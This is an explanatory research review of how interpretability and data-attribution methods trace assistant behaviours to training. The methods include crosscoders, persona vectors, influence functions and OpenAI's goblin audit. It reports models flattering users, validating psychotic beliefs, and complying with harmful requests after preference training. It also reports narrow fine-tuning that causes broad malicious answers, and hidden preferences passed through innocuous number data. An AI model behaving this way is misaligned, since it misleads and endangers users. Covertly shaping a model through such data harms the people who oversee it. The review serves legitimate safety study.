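Released models differ in their training data, methods and history, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. He fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short problems in four formats, such as plain text or a reversed answer. The format was specified by an ordinary instruction in one condition and by an arbitrary code such as "DAX" in the other. The problems and correct replies were the same in both conditions, and the models used the right format at least 99.8 per cent of the time in each.

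Learning the codes made the late layers depend more on the early ones. The interaction between them was larger by 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. The increase appeared with all three random seeds for each model, but its size varied widely, from 3.05 to 9.50 logits in Qwen. Zhou suggests that the base model already understands a familiar instruction, whereas the early layers must learn to interpret a new code.

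If the explanation is right, something similar might happen with personas. Training an assistant to be warm when the system prompt says "be warm" could rely on what the base model's early layers already do, while training it to be warm in response to a product code might not. Because the replies could be the same in both cases, dividing the credit between early and late layers would require looking inside the network.

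Cross-patching measures a local effect, which Zhou says is not the total effect of fine-tuning. The method selects the first place where two models disagree, and at randomly chosen later disagreements the interaction was only 56 per cent as large. The first disagreement after the ice-cube plan might also be over a greeting or a line break, so to study flattery it would be better to fix the words "Your plan is" and compare tokens that express praise with tokens that express doubt.

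The average interaction was positive at every split depth tested, but it fell from about 1.8 at the halfway point to 0.34 when Zhou replaced only the last block. Because hybrid networks produce states that neither model would reach alone, Zhou also checked the result by realigning the states of each pair of models before combining them. This left the interaction almost unchanged.

For Tülu 3, the interaction was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.73 after preference training and 2.20 at the end. These figures don't measure the same choices, because each checkpoint first disagrees with the base model in different places and over different tokens. We therefore can't conclude from them that preference training caused most of the increase.

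### Features that only the assistant has

A TuCo of 20 per cent or an interaction of 1.7 logits does not show what post-training added. Model diffing aims to identify this by comparing the concepts that two models represent internally. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested one tool for model diffing, the crosscoder, on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

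A crosscoder learns a dictionary of features. For any text, it approximates both models' activations by adding up a small number of them:

base activations ≈ Σ fⱼ × dⱼ(base)

assistant activations ≈ Σ fⱼ × dⱼ(assistant)

Here fⱼ is how active feature j is on this text, and it is the same for both models. Each model has its own direction dⱼ for the feature. (The full formula also adds a constant for each model.) If the base model has no use for a feature, its direction should shrink towards zero. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, compares the lengths of the two directions. Written for the assistant, the ratio is

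Rⱼ = ‖dⱼ(assistant)‖ / (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(assistant)‖)

A ratio near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a ratio near 1 suggests one that only the assistant has. Earlier researchers found assistant-only features and assumed that fine-tuning had introduced those concepts.

Minder and colleagues found that many of these features were artefacts of how the crosscoder learns. The standard version is trained with a penalty on the length of every direction, which keeps the number of active features small. Suppose the concept "the user has said something false" is present in both models but five times weaker in the base model. A short base direction would improve the approximation only slightly. If the penalty outweighs that improvement, training sets the base direction to zero, and the concept looks new. A concept can also look new because the crosscoder represents it with one feature in the assistant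 and a different combination of features in the base model.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly new feature and found the multiple of its assistant direction that best fitted the base model's activations. They did the same for the assistant's activations and divided the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Most of the 3,176 features that had seemed exclusive to the assistant in the standard crosscoder failed this test.

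A version called BatchTopK largely avoids the problem. It has no penalty on length and keeps only the most active features in each batch of texts. Most of its chat-only features passed the test, and many were easy to interpret. One activated strongly on "When were you scared?" and much less on "When are people scared?", so it seems to track questions about the model's own experiences.

A crosscoder works on a single answer because the activities fⱼ belong to a particular text. A researcher could list the features active just before "brilliant" and mark those the base model lacks. To test whether such features affect predictions, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first few tokens of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions,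 and the other half closed 6 per cent.

Even using the chat model's directions for every feature closed only 59 per cent of the gap over whole replies. Replacing just the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not capture closed slightly more. A list of active features may therefore omit whatever produced the flattery.

About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Using the chat model's activations only at those markers did about as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. Much of what post-training adds may therefore depend on the markers, so a comparison on text without them could miss it.

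Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that the model now uses in different situations. The chat-only features are therefore compatible both with post-training selecting an existing character and with it making a new one.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and miss features that belong to only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, explain that the standard design favours shared features because those help approximate both models at once. Their version reserves part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known answers, it recovered more of the features that belonged to one model, but it usually produced more false positives too.

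They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. The features specific to Qwen included one that controlled whether answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and those specific to Llama included one for American exceptionalism. Adding or subtracting the Qwen feature switched censorship on and off. But the two models come from different companies and have no common base, so the comparison can't show whether pretraining or post-training produced either feature.

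Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have exposed GPT-4o's flattery before release, without anyone having to suspect it beforehand. But their dictionary had 131,072 features, and someone would still have had to recognise the important one among the harmless differences between two versions of a model.

### One scale for prompts and training

When the trait is already known, researchers can use persona vectors to compare the effect of an instruction with the effect of training. These vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are activation directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy.

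The recipe is the subtraction described at the start, with an added check. As *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes it, a second model first scores the answers, and researchers discard those that are incoherent or fail to follow the instruction. The reading for any new answer is its projection onto the resulting vector v:

reading = (h · v) / ‖v‖

where h is the answer's average activation. Since the formula doesn't refer to the cause of the activation, it can measure a change of prompt and a change of weights in the same units.

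Suppose a researcher measures flattery in a model before and after further training, with and without an instruction to be encouraging. The figures are invented.

| | No instruction | Instruction to be encouraging |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 2 | 5 |
| After the training | 6 | 7 |

The instruction alone raises the reading by 3 and the training alone raises it by 4, but together they raise it by only 5. The interaction is −2, so their effects partly overlap, much as an instruction and a stored memory may each be enough to produce flattery. A behavioural test might not reveal this if the assistant flattered in nearly every reply once either was present.

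These units measure an internal state, and the same reading doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. The readings may also mix traits, so measuring several at once is worthwhile. If the vectors for flattery and warmth have a cosine of 0.5 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), a change of 4 units in pure warmth shows up as 2 units of flattery. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracts vectors for 53 traits and also tests the effect of adding two together.

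### How far training resembles steering

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning can cause. In one such change, a model fine-tuned only to delete files began giving malicious answers to general questions. Adding the "evil" vector to a model's activations produces similar behaviour, and subtracting it suppresses that behaviour.

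*Where is the Mind?* offers the explanation that fine-tuning can, in effect, add a constant vector b to the network's activations. If b = αv, where v is an existing persona vector, fine-tuning has the same effect as a researcher adding αv while the model runs. On this account, the model can fit the training data more easily by moving as a whole towards an existing character than by learning a new, narrow habit.

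The equivalence holds only if b lies along v, which a researcher can check. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the average activations by 10 units, of which 4 are along the evil vector. The rest of the shift, √(100 − 16) or about 9.2 units, is perpendicular to the persona vector, so the vector does not describe it. Those 4 units might still cause all the malicious answers, so it matters that subtracting the vector suppresses them. Fine-tuning can also shift the activations by different amounts on different texts, which no single constant can match.

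*Personality Vector* (2025) compares prompting and fine-tuning more directly. It gives Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a personality by each method, then measures the cosine similarity between the two versions' hidden states as they answer a personality questionnaire. The similarity stays above 0.90 at every layer, which the paper takes as a sign of strong alignment between prompted and trained traits.

That figure seems to refer to whole hidden states. If so, it is less impressive than it sounds, because the states of two versions of a model reading the same question have much in common whatever their personalities. If the default state is (10, 0), a prompt that shifts it to (10, 1) and training that shifts it to (10, −1) have exactly opposite effects, yet the two resulting states have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting the default state first would give a cosine of −1. A persona vector avoids much of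 this problem because the subtraction that produces it removes whatever the two sets of answers share.

### Persona vectors in early pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* looked for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) in 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers instead described a character called Alex, who intended to cause harm in one version and had strong ethics in another. The model then continued a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".

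The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, after roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, since the method works only once the model can write coherent text. The evil trait was near full strength almost at once, while the humour trait had barely emerged by the end.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity close to zero, so 0.3 is a meaningful resemblance, but the vectors' directions still changed a lot during pretraining. Later vectors generally steered the finished assistant more strongly than the earliest ones.

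The vector for a trait also depends on the kind of text it is extracted from. The researchers extracted a vector for evil from descriptions of Alex, another from dialogues and a third from stories. The three had cosines below 0.5 with one another, although each could make the model more evil in all three formats. On the final base model, the vector from descriptions raised the average score for evil by 7 to 22 points out of 100, depending on the format. These are clear effects, but most continuations would still not have been thoroughly evil.

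The results were broadly similar in Apertus 8B, a multilingual model whose earliest available checkpoint came after 1.4 per cent of pretraining. But evil vectors taken from its checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, so directions found early in pretraining don't always remain usable.

The vector's early date is only limited evidence for attribution. A model needs to represent flattery both to predict what a flatterer will write and to recognise flattery and avoid it, so a polite assistant and a fawning one could both have inherited the same vector. They differ in how far along that vector their activations lie when they answer an ordinary user, and post-training can change this a great deal.

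In Olmo 3, adding the sycophancy vector had a smaller effect after preference training, and the researchers conclude that this stage is mainly responsible for suppressing personas. Yet in the tests by Yang and colleagues, which involved no steering, the same model became slightly more sycophantic at this stage. These results are compatible because the first concerns how much steering changes the model, while the second concerns how the model behaves without it. A model that is already more sycophantic may also have less room to become more so. Measuring activations along the vector at each checkpoint, on ordinary questions without steering, would show whether the model's default state had also changed.

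## Tracing a behaviour to training stages and training data

Measurements at successive checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared, but not what the finished assistant would be like if the developer had left a stage out, because later training might have produced the same behaviour anyway. Cross-tuning answers this question by training new models, which is expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the answer from records of the original training run, and to trace a behaviour to the training examples that produced it.

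### Estimating the effect of a skipped stage

Zhang and colleagues write the effect of a stage S on the finished model as

τ = γ(x, θ_K) − γ(x, θ_K(0_S))

Here θ_K stands for the weights after all K training steps, and θ_K(0_S) for the weights the model would have had without the steps in S. The function γ measures behaviour on an input x. For the ice-cube plan, γ could be the log-probability of the word "brilliant", and a positive τ would mean the stage made the word more likely.

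Zhang and colleagues estimate this difference without retraining and call the result the AA-Score, for "accountability attribution".

1. Take one training step and record how it changed the weights and the optimiser's momentum (a fading total of recent updates that affects the next one).
2. Carry this change forward through every later step. Each later step depends on the weights it starts from, so it may shrink or enlarge the change. The curvature of the training loss at that step gives an estimate of how much.
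3. Multiply what remains at the end by the gradient of γ, which lists how much the behaviour would change for a small change in each weight.
4. Add up the results for all the steps in the stage.

Suppose a model has a single weight. One training step raises the weight by 0.4, and each of the three later steps shrinks that difference by 10 per cent, leaving 0.4 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.29. If γ rises by 2 for each unit of weight, the step contributed about 0.58 to γ.

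In their language experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model to detect toxic comments. In the data, words for religious and other groups tend to occur in comments labelled toxic, so a model can learn to treat a word such as "Christian" as a sign of toxicity. They divided one pass through 5,000 comments into ten stages and gave each a score estimating how much it had taught the model to rely on such words. Eight stages had positive scores and two had negative ones. As the scores predicted, retraining without the three highest-scoring stages reduced the model's reliance on the words, and retraining without the two negative stages increased it.

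They also trained a model in three stages on comments about different groups, then retrained it, leaving out each stage in turn. Across test comments, the estimated effects of the three stages correlated with the real ones at 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97. On photographs of faces, the correlations were lower, from 0.55 to 0.84. These correlations don't show whether the estimates were the right size, since estimates that were all half the true effect would still correlate perfectly.

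The estimate relies on the skipped run staying close to the real one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

(L_γ × D_S² / 2) × e^(2ηΛ(K − min S))

D_S is the total size of the skipped updates, η is the learning rate, Λ measures how unstable training is, and K − min S is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. L_γ depends mainly on how sharply the loss and the behaviour curve. Because D_S is squared, a stage with ten times as many updates of the same size has a bound 100 times as large, other things being equal. The exponential term can grow much faster. If ηΛ is 0.01, it is about 7 when 100 steps remain and about 485 million when 1,000 remain. Actual errors may be far below the bound, but the proof offers little assurance about pretraining, the longest and earliest stage.

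The method also doesn't account for interactions between stages. Because it adds up effects step by step, its estimate for skipping two stages always equals the sum of its estimates for skipping each one. If a behaviour needs both stages, this sum counts the same loss twice.

These experiments are also tiny compared with the training of a production model. The largest language model in the scaling tests had 410 million parameters and was trained on at most 8,000 examples, less than 1 per cent of the number used in Olmo 2's supervised fine-tuning. The method requires a detailed record of the training run, which outsiders rarely have. Zhang and colleagues describe its use on large models as an open question.

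### Influence functions

Scoring a whole training stage helps little when the harmful examples are spread throughout training. When Zhang and colleagues mixed doctored images into every batch of an image model's training data, their scores no longer clearly identified the source of the problem. For such cases, they recommend methods that score individual examples.

The classic method is the influence function, which Koh and Liang used in 2017 to explain the predictions of machine-learning models and which Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the influence of training example m on a behaviour φ as

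influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_m

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ_m describes how the loss on example m changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the whole training loss, and its inverse converts the example's gradient into a shift of the weights. The gradient ∇φ converts that shift into a change in behaviour. The sign is negative because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

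The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is generally not the case for large language models. H would also have 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so researchers approximate it or drop it. Paulo and colleagues found that comparing only the directions of the two gradients worked almost as well as a much slower approximation of the full formula.

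Scoring pretraining data is harder still. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that scores for single documents were too noisy to show which parts of Olmo 3's pretraining data supported which abilities, so they combined the scores into 576 groups, one for each pairing of 24 topics with 24 formats. Reasoning about social situations and reasoning about science drew on clearly different groups. When the model was made to unlearn a high-scoring topic, such as literature for social reasoning, it lost more of the matching ability than under a random baseline, which the researchers consider a partial causal check.

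Searching training data by topic is somewhat useful for tracing broad abilities, but less promising for a habit such as flattery, which can occur in texts on any topic.

### Accidental patterns in post-training data

Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach something specific. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models also learn accidental patterns from these datasets. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Its answers depended heavily on the exact wording. In 20 attempts at each question, the model always answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?".

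Murray and colleagues built one tool, SURF, to find such failures and another, TURF, to trace them to training data. SURF starts with a description of the failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user, and a long list of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian". It picks up to five features at random and has a language model write a prompt that combines them. The assistant answers, and a second model scores the answer for the failure from 0 to 100. In the next round, SURF is more likely to pick features from high-scoring prompts. Because SURF searches for failures, the share of failures in its output is a poor guide to how common they are in ordinary use.

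Tülu 3 sometimes answered with unrequested code when the prompt used formal language. TURF traced this failure to the training data.

1. In advance, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training reply. Software sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning.
2. For the failed answer, a model identifies the feature most responsible for the failure, which here was that the reply "provides extensive code examples".
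3. TURF finds the 1,000 descriptions of training replies that are most similar to this feature.
4. It looks up the prompts that belong to those replies and counts how often each cluster occurs. It then picks the feature of the failed prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

The winning feature was highly formal, elaborate vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. For instance, "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, with 85 per cent of those in a single coding dataset. The model seems to have learned that formal language signals that the user wants code.

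The count alone is weak evidence because TURF doesn't adjust for how common a cluster is. If most prompts were in English, a cluster for "written in English" would also score highly. The concentration of "elucidate" in one coding dataset is more convincing, and retraining gives stronger evidence still.

Murray and colleagues retrained models to study another failure, in which Tülu 3 denied true claims about inventions, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 of its training examples correct false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Removing these examples, or adding examples that accept true claims, reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims. Removing the rest of the dataset the examples came from, which taught the model to push back against users in general,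 also reduced the false denials. The cause was therefore partly the examples about inventions and partly data unrelated to inventions, which a search for the topic would have missed.

A further experiment shows that the base model alone does not explain one of Tülu 3's behaviours. Tülu 3 often ends two-part maths solutions with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that accompanies 93 per cent of such problems in its fine-tuning data. Models trained without the phrase never used it.

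The amount of data can also be a misleading guide to its effect. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training examples taught it which institute had made it, but they were enough to make it sometimes name that institute as the maker of other companies' models.

TURF covers only supervised fine-tuning data. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the learned patterns and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues found no way to predict which. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made failures in Claude models much rarer, so testing a model without its system prompt can exaggerate how often a pattern appears in the finished product.

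### Ranking preference data with a probe

Preference data need a different approach, because each example is a pair of replies and the model learns from the contrast. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, traces a fault that appeared in Olmo 2 7B during preference training. Before this stage, the model refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied with some of them, but only if they included a formatting instruction. One example is a request for a message of no more than 50 words that spreads false information about a competitor.

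The method compares two kinds of difference, both calculated from activations in the model as it was before preference training. Write a(·) for the average activation over a reply:

b = mean of [a(reply after preference training) − a(reply before it)]

dᵢ = a(preferred reply in pair i) − a(rejected reply in pair i)

The first formula averages over 150 harmful requests on which the two checkpoints behaved differently. The result is a direction that represents the new behaviour, much as a persona vector represents a trait. The researchers then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by the cosine similarity between b and dᵢ. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred reply complied with a harmful or explicit request that the other reply refused.

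To check the ranking, Goodfire changed the data, repeated the preference training and tested each new model on 120 real requests of the same kind.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected replies in the highest-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the replies | 84% |

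Removing the ranked pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, eliminated most of the behaviour. The method did better than both a gradient-based method and a language model that judged the toxicity of replies, except when the researchers removed only a few pairs. It cost about $30 to run on the full dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model.

Swapping removes examples that favour compliance and adds examples that favour refusal, so it combines removing a cause with applying a remedy. Its larger effect therefore doesn't show that the original labels caused 78 per cent of the behaviour. The result for the four models is also hard to compare with the others, because it may have involved removing more data. Still, it suggests that developers should record which model wrote each reply, since that information can be as useful as the text.

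### Why a top-ranked example is not an explanation

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* applies Goodfire's method to Olmo 3 7B, which had learned during preference training to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The preferred reply complied with the user in the highest-ranked pair and refused in the lowest-ranked pair. The highest-ranked pair seems to explain the change, but any ranking would have examples at both ends, and this one couldn't explain why those at the top outweighed those at the bottom.

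The article therefore proposes a harder test, which is to use the data to predict, before training, how a model will change. The researchers measured 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health, with 43,960 questions that each forced a choice between two values. In Olmo 3, safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning, fell during preference training and changed little during reinforcement learning. To predict these changes, the researchers built an activation direction for each value and measured the dataset's average projection onto it.

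The predicted and actual changes were usually positively correlated, but the article calls its results "somewhat inconclusive". Many of the values rise and fall with a model's general readiness to refuse, so a method that predicted only whether refusals would increase could appear to predict dozens of values. The activation method sometimes did better than such a method would.

In one preference dataset, the preferred replies were safer than the rejected ones, so the method wrongly predicted that training would make Olmo safer. Training made Olmo less safe because even the preferred replies were less safe than what it would have written by itself. Someone reading the pairs would probably have made the same mistake. An example's effect depends on the model being trained as well as on the example's content.

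In another case, the researchers trained Olmo on faulty code, and some of its safety-related values weakened. A method based on the meaning of the text couldn't predict this because the prompts were harmless coding questions. The method based on Olmo's activations predicted it moderately well.

### Emergent misalignment

The faulty code is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025 in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. The effect did not appear when the model was told that the bad code was for educational purposes, so it depends on the context as well as the code.

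Paulo and colleagues studied which training examples are responsible. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and then asked it 44 questions, most about other topics. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned. They then retrained the model on reduced datasets, with 12 runs for each. WildGuard, in the table, is a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

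| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All examples | about 45% |
| Random 20% removed | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% removed, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20% removed, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The examples differ in influence, and how harmful an example looks is a poor predictor of its influence. Removing the most influential fifth lowers the rate of misaligned answers by only 5 percentage points, but the choice of examples matters more when the training set is small. When the researchers trained on only 5 per cent of the data, or about 295 examples, the rate ranged from about 20 to 60 per cent, depending on which examples they chose.

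Both results make sense if the behaviour is overdetermined, meaning that many different subsets of the training data are each enough to cause it. To judge what a group of examples can do, a researcher therefore needs to train both on it alone and without it.

Part of the difference between subsets may reflect how well the model learned to give bad advice. After training on only the least influential fifth of the data, it gave bad career advice just under 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent after training on all of it.

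The ranking also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen and Llama models. All the models became misaligned, but influence scores worked best on the model used to compute them. An investigator who has the training data but not the model could therefore only approximate the ranking.

*Concept Influence* (2026) found similar differences between examples in other datasets, including one of mistakes in school maths problems. It studied two traits, sycophancy and "evil". A search for training data on the same topic as a malicious answer is unlikely to lead to arithmetic or career advice, but in emergent misalignment the training data may have nothing in common with the answer except that both are bad.

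### Subliminal learning

Even that resemblance is absent in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal. The teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 examples.
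3. A second model, the student, trains on these examples without the prompt about the animal.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. The next table shows how often it did so after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The system prompts in the experiment said only that the model was Qwen or ChatGPT and a helpful assistant.

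| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

Students picked up the preference from the numbers, but showed it strongly only when training and testing used the same named system prompt. The student trained as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in almost every answer when tested as ChatGPT and in almost none when tested as Qwen. The line about ChatGPT doesn't mention animals, and it had no such effect on the other two students.

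The effect also depends on the training method. These students used LoRA, whose rank limits how many independent directions of change the added weights can make. When the students answered as Qwen, the rate for wolves peaked at rank 32 and fell at higher ranks. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Training all the weights removed the effect.

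Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA, which fits their results for open models. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies there.

Neither a word search, such as the one OpenAI ran for creatures in its fine-tuning data, nor a person reading all 10,000 examples would find any wolves in these files. Retraining on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal would reveal the cause. A record of which model wrote the data, and the system prompt it had at the time, might also reveal it.

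## Two investigations by a developer: creature words and flattery in ChatGPT

A word is much easier to search for than a preference hidden in numbers. When OpenAI investigated why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, it could search the answers, reward scores and training data. It published its findings in April 2026. A year earlier, it had investigated a sudden rise in flattery, with less success in isolating the cause.

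### From a complaint to a count

The goblin investigation began after users complained that GPT‑5.1, launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

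These counts show that the habit went beyond a few screenshots, but they rule out very few causes. A launch can change the weights, the persona instructions and the mix of users at once, and OpenAI thinks the habit may have begun before GPT‑5.1. The percentages aren't enough to tell how common the words were, since a rise from 4 to 11 replies in 100,000 would also be 175 per cent.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the reply needs. They recommend measuring two rates:

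incidence = replies that contain the word / all replies

unwarranted incidence = replies in which the word is unnecessary / all replies

Mentioning a goblin in a summary of a fantasy novel adds to the incidence but not to the unwarranted incidence. OpenAI later made a similar distinction when it looked for other creature words. It found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

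OpenAI did not find the early numbers alarming. A few months later, GPT‑5.4 brought a bigger increase, and users noticed. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a post on the forum Hacker News, the user pants2 counted three goblins in four messages, one of them in the phrase "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI then began a second analysis.

### The Nerdy personality

This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by the personality the user had selected. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. To compare the rates, suppose there were 100,000 responses and 300 mentions. Nerdy would have 200 mentions in 2,500 responses, or 8 per 100, and all the other traffic would have 100 mentions in 97,500 responses, or about 0.1 per 100. The Nerdy rate is therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere, whatever the real totals are:

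(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. The concentration does show that most of the mentions didn't come from a cause that affects all traffic equally. But people who choose a nerdy personality may ask about role-playing games more often than others do, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the persona from that of its users.

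The persona instructions called for "playful use of language" and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. The parts OpenAI published don't mention creatures, and OpenAI says the instructions only partly explained the habit.

Growth over time is harder to attribute to the users. A chart in OpenAI's post compares goblin mentions in GPT‑5.4 with those in GPT‑5.2.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
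|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | fell |

A rise of 3,881 per cent means that the new figure is about 40 times the old one. If the rate in all other traffic had risen as much as it did under the default personality, the Nerdy rate under GPT‑5.2 would have been about 3 times the rate elsewhere (78 × 1.64 / 39.8). Users' interests would have had to change abruptly between the two versions to raise that ratio from 3 to 78. A change in the weights is a more plausible explanation, provided that OpenAI had not rewritten the persona instructions in the meantime.

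Kerns (2026), in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while*, applies the 40-fold increase to ChatGPT as a whole. Under the same assumption about the other traffic, and if Nerdy's share of responses didn't change, the overall increase would have been about 4.5-fold.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT‑5.4 Thinking dropped. The users who had chosen Nerdy presumably kept asking the same sorts of questions, so the drop is further evidence that their questions were not the main cause. If the rate of goblin mentions in replies to these users had fallen to the average for other replies, total mentions would have fallen by about 66 per cent. OpenAI could test this more directly by rerunning Nerdy users' logged questions without the persona instructions and other users' questions with those instructions.

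### The reward audit

The weights had changed, so OpenAI looked for the part of training responsible. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it took replies written during reinforcement learning and compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. For each dataset and each reward signal, the comparison amounts to

uplift = mean reward with a creature word − mean reward without one

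The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. OpenAI found that its uplift was positive in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited.

Comparing replies to the same task removes the problem of users asking different questions. It doesn't show that the reward favoured the word itself, because a reply with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in a few thousand replies, leaving everything else alone and scoring them again. If the scores stayed the same, the reward would be for playfulness, and goblins would have spread because playful replies mention them more often. The model would learn to write about goblins more in either case, but the remedies differ, because a developer can correct a preference for one word without giving up the playful style.

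The figure of 76.2 per cent is the share of datasets with a positive uplift and doesn't measure the size of the preference. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were. The smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If the reward had no preference and each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more out of 21 would show a positive uplift about 1.3 per cent of the time. That is fairly strong evidence of a preference if the signal was chosen in advance, but weaker if it was chosen because it stood out among many. With several hundred datasets, the same percentage would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

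### Spread beyond the persona

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so the reward alone didn't explain the goblins in other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to responses given without the instructions.

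The two rates could also have risen together because of a common cause. If another reward favoured playful replies in every conversation, mentions would increase with and without the Nerdy instructions. The audit makes this less likely, since only one reward stood out. Repeating the training without that reward would test this directly, but OpenAI does not report having done so.

The production figures are also hard to reconcile with equal growth, because mentions increased about 40-fold under Nerdy but by only 64 per cent under the default personality. The training curves may cover a different period, or the default personality's instructions and later training may have limited the increase. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear how much of the increase outside Nerdy came from transfer.

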